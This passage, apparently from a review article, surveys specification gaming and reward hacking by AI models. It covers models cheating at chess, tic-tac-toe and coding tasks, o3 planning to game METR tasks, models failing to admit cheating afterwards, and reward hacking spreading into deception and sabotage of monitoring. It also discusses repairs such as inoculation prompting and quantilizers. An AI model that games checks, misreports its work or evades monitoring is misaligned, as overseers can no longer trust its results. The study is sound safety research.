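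| It is evil and aims to win | 11% | 75% | 48% |
| It will do anything to succeed | 28% | 62% | 36% |
| It always finds a creative way to win | 63% | 80% | 81% |
| It never considers a move that would lead to losing | 3% | 0% | 0% |

When simply told to win, the models nearly always made an ordinary move in a game they were certain to lose. Including the word "creative" in the prompt had the largest effect. Malmqvist reports an average of 77.3% for that prompt, but the three rates in the paper's table average 74.7%.

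Given the prompt about never losing, the models instead chose to leave the game in 51% to 66% of answers, depending on the model. Every move led to defeat, so leaving was the only way to follow the instruction literally, as pausing was for Murphy's program in Tetris. Malmqvist calls this another form of specification gaming but does not count it in the rates above. It is mild at most, since people often resign lost games.

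Under similarly plain instructions, OpenAI's reasoning models altered a lost game much more readily in the chess test than in the tic-tac-toe test. The chess models took many steps in a real system, where they could explore and discover that they were losing. The tic-tac-toe models gave one answer to a description, so their low rate is weak evidence of what they would do with more time and real access.

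### Do impossible tasks invite it?

Both studies tell a model to win a game that it cannot win by playing. A sensible reader might conclude that the user wants to see whether the model can find another way. The chess prompt also suggested that the model look around before starting. METR similarly suggests that models may treat its own tests as puzzles where unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If the user did want such a solution, it would not count as specification gaming, just as a zero-star run of Super Mario 64 does not.

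The effect of wording partly supports this objection. To find out how far the objection holds, researchers need tasks that a model can complete honestly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In three of the eight, the task is impossible, twice because a programming problem has an incorrect test and once because a list of tasks is missing a description. In the rest, the model can do what the user wants, though it may get a lower score for doing so.

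In one setting, the model works in customer service and must send every customer a link for rating its performance. Half the customers are friendly and half are rude, so the model can raise its ratings by leaving out the link for the rude ones. The researchers measure gaming as the difference in omission rates between the two groups, so a model that omitted the link for 30% of rude customers and 10% of friendly ones would have a rate of 20%. Another model sorts a user's email and can hide a message that recommends a better email assistant. A third has a sales quota that it can reach only by recording invalid sales.

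Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 gamed the most and the two Claude models the least. The behaviour therefore isn't confined to impossible tasks or to chess. But some of the settings are artificial. In one multiple-choice test, the prompt includes a statement that a particular wrong answer will probably score highest, so it's unclear whether the user wants the right answer or the points.

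The lack of an honest way out does not fully explain the gaming. When the researchers told models in the three impossible settings that they could skip a task or give up, gaming rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed the same or rose slightly for the others. The option worked well for the missing task description, where it brought every model below 3% except Grok, at 7%. It worked less well for the faulty programming tests.

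They also told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. That brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but reduced it much less in the programming ones. Users would probably see a smaller effect in everyday work, because they can't forbid an exploit they don't know exists.

### Harder games, and threats that hardly matter

Difficulty affects how often models cheat well before a game becomes as hopeless as chess against an unbeatable engine. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in 21 text games, such as a file that contained the answer, and used software to record each time a model took one. They then made three of the games harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle. Most of the five models they tested used the shortcuts more often as the games became harder.

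Roth and colleagues also changed the instructions. All five models used the shortcuts less when told to follow the rules, and less again when told explicitly not to hack, but the rate did not reach zero. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it failed had only a small effect by comparison, and the Claude and Gemini models used shortcuts less often under pressure.

That seems at odds with the chess and tic-tac-toe results, where "at all costs" and "will do anything" raised the rates. A likely reason is that those phrases give permission as well as adding pressure, while a threat adds pressure without changing what the user appears to allow.

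One weakness of the tests in text games is that most prompts explained the rules but did not say whether the model could open other files on the computer. A model might open one out of curiosity. That explanation is less convincing when the behavior repeats, and in series of ten Wordle games, a model that had used the hidden answer once almost always used it again.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to get round it that it set off a security alert, although nobody had prompted it to cheat or told it that the task was impossible. Impossible tasks make gaming more likely, but they also occur by accident in ordinary work.

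### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* also compares models before and after reasoning training, in which reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that software can check. The researchers tested four pairs of models with published weights. In each pair, the later model gamed more often, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a 50% rise would take a model from gaming in 10% of tests to 15%.

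The smallest increase came from the pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate other models' written reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose in every setting but one. It rose by 43% in the settings without coding and by 301%, to about four times the earlier level, in those with coding. All four later models had trained on mathematics and programming problems, which fits the idea that they carried habits over from training.

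But part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because some earlier models made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to game them. The researchers also could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits during training or only a general way of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find.

Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in that comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed most, or tied for most, when they did no reasoning.

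### Whether models recognise what the user meant

After o3 produced a plan to game one programming task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The question could have prompted that answer by sounding like an accusation, but o3 reliably defended what it had done on some other tasks, so its answers depended on the task and not just the question.

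METR also tried rewording a task that o3 often gamed, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

| Sentence added | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
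| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that medical researchers would use the result, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, 95% and 80% differ by only three runs, so the apparent increase may be due to chance. Still, none of the sentences in the table came close to ending the behaviour. The same kind of request had cut o3's rate of attempted cheating at chess from 72% to 12%, so an instruction's effect on one task is a poor guide to its effect on another.

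People rarely behaved like this on METR's tasks, even though METR paid them more for better scores. METR knows of one person who gamed a task the way the models did. The comparison makes people look slightly better than it should, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

In 2026, AISI got less clear answers from newer models when it asked them, after a security test, how they had behaved. They did not consistently admit attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they seem to have misunderstood what the rules allowed. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. Often the reasoning did not address whether the action was cheating.

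The evidence thus rules out a general claim about whether models knowingly go against the user's intention. Some models game a task and can say afterwards that the user did not want this, which the CoastRunners agent could not have said. But a correct answer afterwards does not show that the model considered the user's intention when it acted.

### Does a trained model want reward?

Such results do not necessarily show that models want a high score for its own sake. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the agent need not come to value the reward. For example, if a designer rewards an agent for picking up rubbish, training strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish, seeking it out and putting it away.

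When language models began to game their tasks widely, some readers thought this refuted Turner's 2022 essay. Turner replied in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that people use "reward hacking" to mean both specification gaming and reward optimisation, where a model tries to increase the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the program that calculates it. The 2022 essay was about reward optimisation, and almost all the observed cases are specification gaming. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that nudged a Claude model towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

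Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, which was that an agent would settle on other goals early in training, before it had any concept of reward, so reward was unlikely to become its main goal. That may be true of an agent that starts from random play, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

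The opposing view is that a model can learn to aim for whatever its grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward. This strategy earns reward in almost every training task, so more training should strengthen it. A model that does this behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader to tell the two apart.

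They worked with saved versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

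| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because, in earlier trials, models that read about only one of them tended to assume that the other wanted the same thing. A change in behaviour could then have been an attempt to please either. Opposite preferences removed this ambiguity, so the larger difference late in training suggests that beliefs about the grader had come to influence behaviour more. On average over 14 programming tests, o3 also sided increasingly with the grader, while conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional law changed its behaviour comparatively little.

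Højmark and colleagues found the same sensitivity in another model, a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On average, it shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These experiments count against the idea that thoughts about reward play no part in what trained models do, but they don't meet the conditions for refuting Turner's prediction. That would take a model from ordinary training that, when it could either complete the task or get a higher reward but not both, chose the reward in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself. In the promise experiment, the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing could get its reward by finishing, so it never had to choose between the task and the reward.

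Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. A model's written reasoning does not settle the question either. As Turner points out, a phrase like "to get higher reward" may loosely mean "to do well", repeat wording from texts about AI, describe a step towards another goal, or express what the model values most.

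A model could alter the chess game because it has a general habit of looking for shortcuts or because it is trying to please an imagined grader, and the results fit both explanations. Experiments that change what the model believes while keeping the task the same can separate these explanations better than more counts of how often models cheat.

### When learned gaming spreads

Learning to game one kind of task can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it cheated successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its misbehaviour scores rose on all six of their other tests. The scores did not rise in a comparison run that used the same tasks but penalised cheating. Rogero reports that the new behaviour included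 deception, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research, and that later training on human feedback removed it from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about cheating beforehand, so the experiment shows that gaming can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

### Rates in late 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in early December 2026 that includes a test of reward hacking with 25 scenarios. The best and worst results differ enormously, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

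| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot also had double-digit rates.

Gray Swan argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that had 20 opportunities a day and behaved as it did in the test would cheat about once every six days at a rate of 0.8%, about four times every five days at 4.1%, and about ten times a day at 50.9%.

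However, a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. This is a reason for caution in applying the 0.8% rate to everyday work, though it doesn't show that the rate is too low.

Other tests give different figures, partly because they give models different opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman (2026), reports rates from 0% to 13.9% for 13 models on multi-step tasks. In AISI's security tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

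Even within one set of tests, a model can avoid one way of cheating and still use another. In Roth and colleagues' text games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden answer file, but it exploited planted bugs in 28% of its series of games. Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answer file in 56% of its series and exploited the bugs in 32%.

More capable models do not consistently game more or less than weaker ones. Rogero's survey includes studies with results in both directions. AISI saw no clear trend in its own tests and suggests that the details of each developer's training matter more than capability alone. Results for OpenAI's recent models are consistent with that. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The two tests differ too much to measure an improvement,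 but Astra, the more capable model, was clearly not the worse of the two.

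## Repairs that have been tried

Many of the repairs described so far were patches. Whidden raised a threshold after his agent stopped at the rippling water, and Sony's team rewrote its collision rules each time the agents found a loophole. A patch comes after an exploit and usually stops only that exploit. Researchers have also tested more general repairs, some intended to prevent exploits that nobody has seen yet.

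### Human judgement in place of the score

Someone who watches the CoastRunners boat for a minute can tell that it isn't racing, even if they couldn't write a formula for good racing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to replace the game score. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The agent plays and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, but its reward comes from a neural network called the reward predictor.
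2. The program takes clips of one to two seconds from the agent's play and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. The reward predictor trains on all the answers collected so far.

The predictor gives every moment of play a reward. Adding these up over a clip gives a total, r, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

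P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

If clip A has a total of 3 and clip B a total of 1, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person picks A. Equal totals give 50%. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. When a person picks the clip with the lower total, training adjusts the predictor to raise that clip's total relative to the other's. People sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 88% to 84%.

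Christiano and colleagues tried this on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The comparisons for each game took about five hours of a person's time and covered less than 1% of the agent's play. To separate the method's limits from human error, they also ran it with a program that always preferred the clip with more points. With the program's answers, the agent matched or nearly matched one trained on the real score in Beam Rider and Pong, but it never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse, though the researchers ran each game with them only once.

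In the racing game Enduro, training an agent on people's choices between clips worked better than training it on the score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points, but people preferred clips that showed any progress towards overtaking. With about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers also trained an agent to drive level with the other cars, which the game's score doesn't reward.

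With human answers, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Short clips could also hide some exploits. Two seconds of the CoastRunners boat hitting a target might look like good racing, and only a longer clip would show that it was going in circles.

The learned reward is also a proxy, and an agent can game it. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, the predictor was never trained on skilled play. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. People therefore have to keep comparing clips as the agent improves.

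Collecting more human comparisons doesn't help if the judges can't see what is wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be holding the object, and the human judges approved. Replacing the score with human judgment had moved the weak point to the judges' view of the scene. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

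### A blocker for Road Runner

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player collects birdseed while running from a coyote. The agents mentioned earlier die on purpose to replay part of level 1, because they earn more there than on level 2, which takes them a long time to master.

In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on level 1. A person watched the agent for the first 4.5 hours of training and stopped every action that was about to kill it. The game carried out a safe action instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers trained a neural network, the blocker, on 20,000 labelled frames from this period, and it took over from the person.

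At first the agent rarely died, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent without any oversight. The blocker had stopped the usual version of the exploit, but the agent had found another one. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The blocker probably missed this because the position looks different from the others in the game.

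The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labels and trained the blocker again. The death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000, compared with one in 200 without oversight, but it never reached zero. Although the rule against dying on level 1 covered both the old trick and the new one, the blocker had learned it only from examples, and the agent's random exploration kept producing situations outside those examples.

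A large penalty for dying, without a blocker, worked less well. The researchers set the penalty higher than anything the agent could gain by dying, but agents still died occasionally. An experiment in Pong suggests why. The researchers forbade the agent to move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden move kept drifting, at times as high as 30%. The agent had to repeat the mistake occasionally to relearn that it was bad. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off further learning and made the agent always take its preferred action.

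The blocker also needs a lot of human time when mistakes are rare. In Pong, the labelling time was

0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per mistake × 120 mistakes ≈ 4.4 hours

A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so the person has to watch longer to collect 120 of them. If the agent had made one mistake per 100,000 frames from the start, the same calculation would give about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year.

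### A program that ruins speedruns

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, where people often discuss AI safety, suggests writing software that detects and blocks glitches in any game while it runs. This tool would need far less labelling. It would find where the game stores things such as the player's position, score and inventory, then watch for sudden changes. If speedrunners could not get round it, its methods might also protect the environments in which developers train AI agents.

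The post gives a scoring rule for the tool:

| What the tool does | Effect on its score |
|---|---|
| Makes the game unplayable | Sets the score to −1 |
| Blocks a glitch | Adds 10 × the importance of the glitch |
| Blocks clever play that uses no glitch | Subtracts 5 × the benefit of that play in the game |
| Slows the game down | Multiplies the score by the proportion of frames dropped |
| Needs recordings of clean play | Subtracts 2 × the hours spent making them ÷ the hours people needed to find the glitch |

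The rule has loopholes of its own. The line about slowness should presumably refer to the proportion of frames kept. As written, a tool that drops 90% of the frames keeps 90% of its score, while one that drops 1% keeps only 1%. The weights also let a tool score well without telling glitches from clever play. A tool that blocks one glitch and one clever move of equal weight earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, so indiscriminate blocking raises the score as long as clever moves are less than twice as common as glitches.

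The poster conceded that the line between playing a game very well and breaking it is fuzzy and hard to formalise. One commenter argued that if human feedback can teach a program to recognise such fuzzy categories, developers can train the agent on it directly and don't need a glitch detector, except perhaps to save money. If it can't, the commenter said, the detector won't work either. The poster replied that the detector would work differently from human feedback and so have different strengths, which would make it a useful addition to other cheap safeguards.

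Another commenter thought a single program for all games was close to impossible, though one for a particular game seemed more feasible. The poster agreed that it would be easy to design a game that defeats the tool, but was asking whether an agent could easily defeat it in an ordinary game. A different objection was that people may want some things that look like glitches. The commenter's example was an AI that gives people wonderful experiences in a virtual world, which could look like cheating their senses. A ban on everything glitch-like might rule out valuable outcomes, especially if it governed an AI too powerful for people to stop. The poster did not propose using it for such an AI.

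The detector would probably flag a jump through the Door of Time, which changes Link's position in a way normal movement can't. But many games move the player suddenly on purpose, through warps and teleporters. The detector would probably miss the CoastRunners boat and the Q\*bert agent that lures enemies off the pyramid, because neither uses a bug.

The idea remains untested. The poster had thought of it 20 minutes before posting it, and put the chance of building a general tool at 25% and the chance that its methods would transfer well to training AI at 50%. If the second figure assumes the tool exists, the chance of both is about one in eight.

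### Choosing a good action instead of the best

Another approach leaves the flawed score alone and limits how hard the agent pursues it. Early stopping, described earlier, does this by ending training before the true score falls. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, called a quantilizer. It starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, in which common actions appear more often than rare ones. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

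With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top 10%. Every action in that group becomes ten times as likely as it was in the full collection, and every action outside it becomes impossible. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, which gives Taylor's bound:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary action

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, puts the limits at 10 times the ordinary harm for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

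Suppose that one in 10,000 human playthroughs of a boat race uses an exploit, that the exploit scores higher than anything else, and that it does 1,000 units of harm. No other playthrough does any harm. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the protection weakens as q shrinks:

| Playthroughs to choose from | Chance of picking the exploit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01% | 0.1 |
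| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 10 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 1,000 |

A designer doesn't have to know what the exploit is, only that it is rare in ordinary play. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. It also raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. Recordings from speedrun.com would be a bad choice for training an ordinary player, because exploits are common in them.

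The bound also weakens when the agent makes many choices in a row. If it picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a sequence of ten actions can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in human play. An agent that chooses whole playthroughs avoids this multiplication, but needs a collection of complete playthroughs to choose from.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested this version on three tasks. One was the Atari game Video Pinball, where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there. Carey used the game score as the proxy and defined the true reward as that score minus a penalty for the time the ball spent between the bumpers. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the highest-scoring games among 380 recorded from human players. A standard agent trained on the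 score got a high score but a low true reward.

The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the standard agent on all three tasks. But in Video Pinball and a task that involved driving a car up a hill, they did somewhat worse than a network that imitated all the human games, good and bad. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only on the third task, which involved a hopping robot, and only when it used the top 1% of recordings.

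That was unexpected, because Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where a theoretical guarantee applied. Taylor's bound requires a limit on how much the proxy can undervalue an action, and the other two tasks had no such limit. The bound also describes an ideal quantilizer, while Carey's networks had to learn from a limited number of recordings, since the top 10% of 380 games is only 38.

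Limiting how much an agent optimises also reduces its performance. A quantilizer based on human play would seldom choose a move as unusual as AlphaGo's Move 37. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such limits to reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

### A penalty for hiding the dirt

If the designer already knows how an agent cheats, the obvious repair is to penalize that behaviour. In October 2026, Osei tested such a penalty in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a 5-by-5 grid. Four squares are dirty and one holds a bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and this count is the proxy. The true reward is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

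An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty of 2 points for each piece covered and for a piece still in the agent's hands at the end. Covering a piece raises the sensor's count by 1, so the agent now lost 1 point overall for each piece it covered.

| Final policy | Sensor's count | Pieces covered | Pieces delivered (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
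| Without the penalty | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| With the penalty | 23 | 0 | 2 |

The sensor's count is the same for both agents, so it could not have revealed which one was cleaning.

Osei proves that in this small world the penalised events account for the whole gap between the proxy and the true reward. Dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's hands, so

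dirt that disappears = dirt delivered + penalised events

For the second agent this gives 3 = 2 + 1. Osei writes that the agent no longer abandoned any dirt, but the 1 means it still held a piece when time ran out.

Besides the penalty, the second agent had 800 episodes of training instead of 500, and half of every batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards those of the agent without a penalty. The penalty may therefore stop the cheating without teaching the agent to clean. Osei trained and tested the agents on a single layout, so the result doesn't show that the repair works in other rooms. The proof also depends on a complete list of the ways dirt can disappear, which is easy to write for a grid with six actions and much harder for a commercial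 game.

### Asking for the cheat during training

Developers of language models have tried asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, rather than forbidding it, and leaving the request out afterwards. This method is called inoculation prompting. Two groups tested it at about the same time in 2025, in papers with the same main title.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the technique with a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learns both habits. If every training example begins with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answers in English when that sentence is absent, though it still often uses capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

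Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to cheating on programming tasks. They trained a model on solutions that return the right answer for one visible test and fail on other inputs. When they asked for such code in the training prompts, the resulting model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests they tried, the model even became better at programming than it had been before training. Unrelated instructions, such as to use only lowercase letters, worked much worse.

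The developer has to know what to ask for, which Wichers and colleagues list as a limitation. Preliminary experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. The wording can matter too. In a test of whether models agree with a user's wrong answer, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective. Prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training generally protect better, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring it out often fail to do so, possibly because the model refuses harmful requests.

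A general prompt can be enough to stop cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three kinds of training data, including examples of reward hacking. This greatly reduced broader misbehaviour in all three cases, but the models still learned the specific behaviour in their data, so those trained on reward hacking still hacked.

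Ariana Azarbal and colleagues proposed a related method, recontextualisation, in October 2025. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) describes how the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. A programming model might write code after a request for a general solution, then train as if the user had said that passing the visible test was enough. The first prompt should reduce the number of cheats in the training data, and the second should keep the model from learning to cheat without permission. Azarbal and colleagues reported that this reduces specification gaming even though the specification stays the same.

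### What inoculation achieves in 2026

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Tests by other researchers have had mixed results. In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated almost every time while the training prompt contained the inoculation sentence and almost never once the researchers removed it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that, in a programming test with reinforcement learning, models trained with inoculation still cheated in 23% to 45% of their answers, depending on the instructions they received afterwards. They cheated in 39% even when instructed not to hack.

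A user can also bring the behaviour back by typing the sentence from training. Africa and Holmes measured this in three models trained on solutions written to pass only particular tests. They used a form of inoculation that mixes in clean examples, and compared it with their own method, which replaces the English sentence with a newly invented token, a unit of text that users cannot type. The table gives the percentage of answers that cheated:

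| Model | No inoculation | Inoculated, ordinary prompt | Inoculated, sentence typed | New token, sentence typed | Before training, sentence typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3 | 4.9 | 75.6 | 29.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma | 98.5 | 5.3 | 80.1 | 73.7 | 96.9 |
| OLMo | 87.1 | 5.7 | 80.9 | 10.4 | 40.1 |

Inoculation almost eliminated the cheating under an ordinary prompt, but the cheating returned in most answers when the researchers typed the sentence or a close variant. The new token helped a lot with Qwen and OLMo but little with Gemma, which had followed the request almost every time even before training. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it. The method also failed in their tests on flattery and harassment.

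Someone who deliberately asks for code that passes only one test gets what they asked for, so this matters less than it would for dangerous advice. The greater risk is that a user types something similar by accident. One of the training prompts that Wichers and colleagues used told the model to just make sure the test passed, and a hurried programmer might easily write the same thing.

### Which repairs need the exploit in advance

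The repairs differ in how much the designer must know before training begins:

| Repair | Must the designer know the exploit? | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the cleaning grid | Yes, every version of it | A complete list of ways to cheat |
| Inoculation prompting | Yes, well enough to describe it | A request that the model follows |
| Road Runner blocker | Only the outcome to prevent | Examples that resemble future attempts |
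| Human comparisons | No | A judge who can recognise the exploit in a short clip |
| Speedrun ruiner | No, if anyone can build it | A way to tell glitches from clever play |
| Quantilizer | No | Human play in which the exploit is rare |

Some repairs from earlier sections require knowing the general type of failure. Sticky actions work against memorised timing on any route, and potential-based shaping prevents a bonus from making it worthwhile to go in circles anywhere. Early stopping doesn't require this knowledge, but the version with a guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward.

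Repairs that don't require knowing the exploit in advance are not necessarily stronger, as the robot's false grasp and Carey's results show. Knowing the exploit doesn't guarantee a successful repair either, since before training their blocker, the Road Runner researchers had read about agents that died on purpose.
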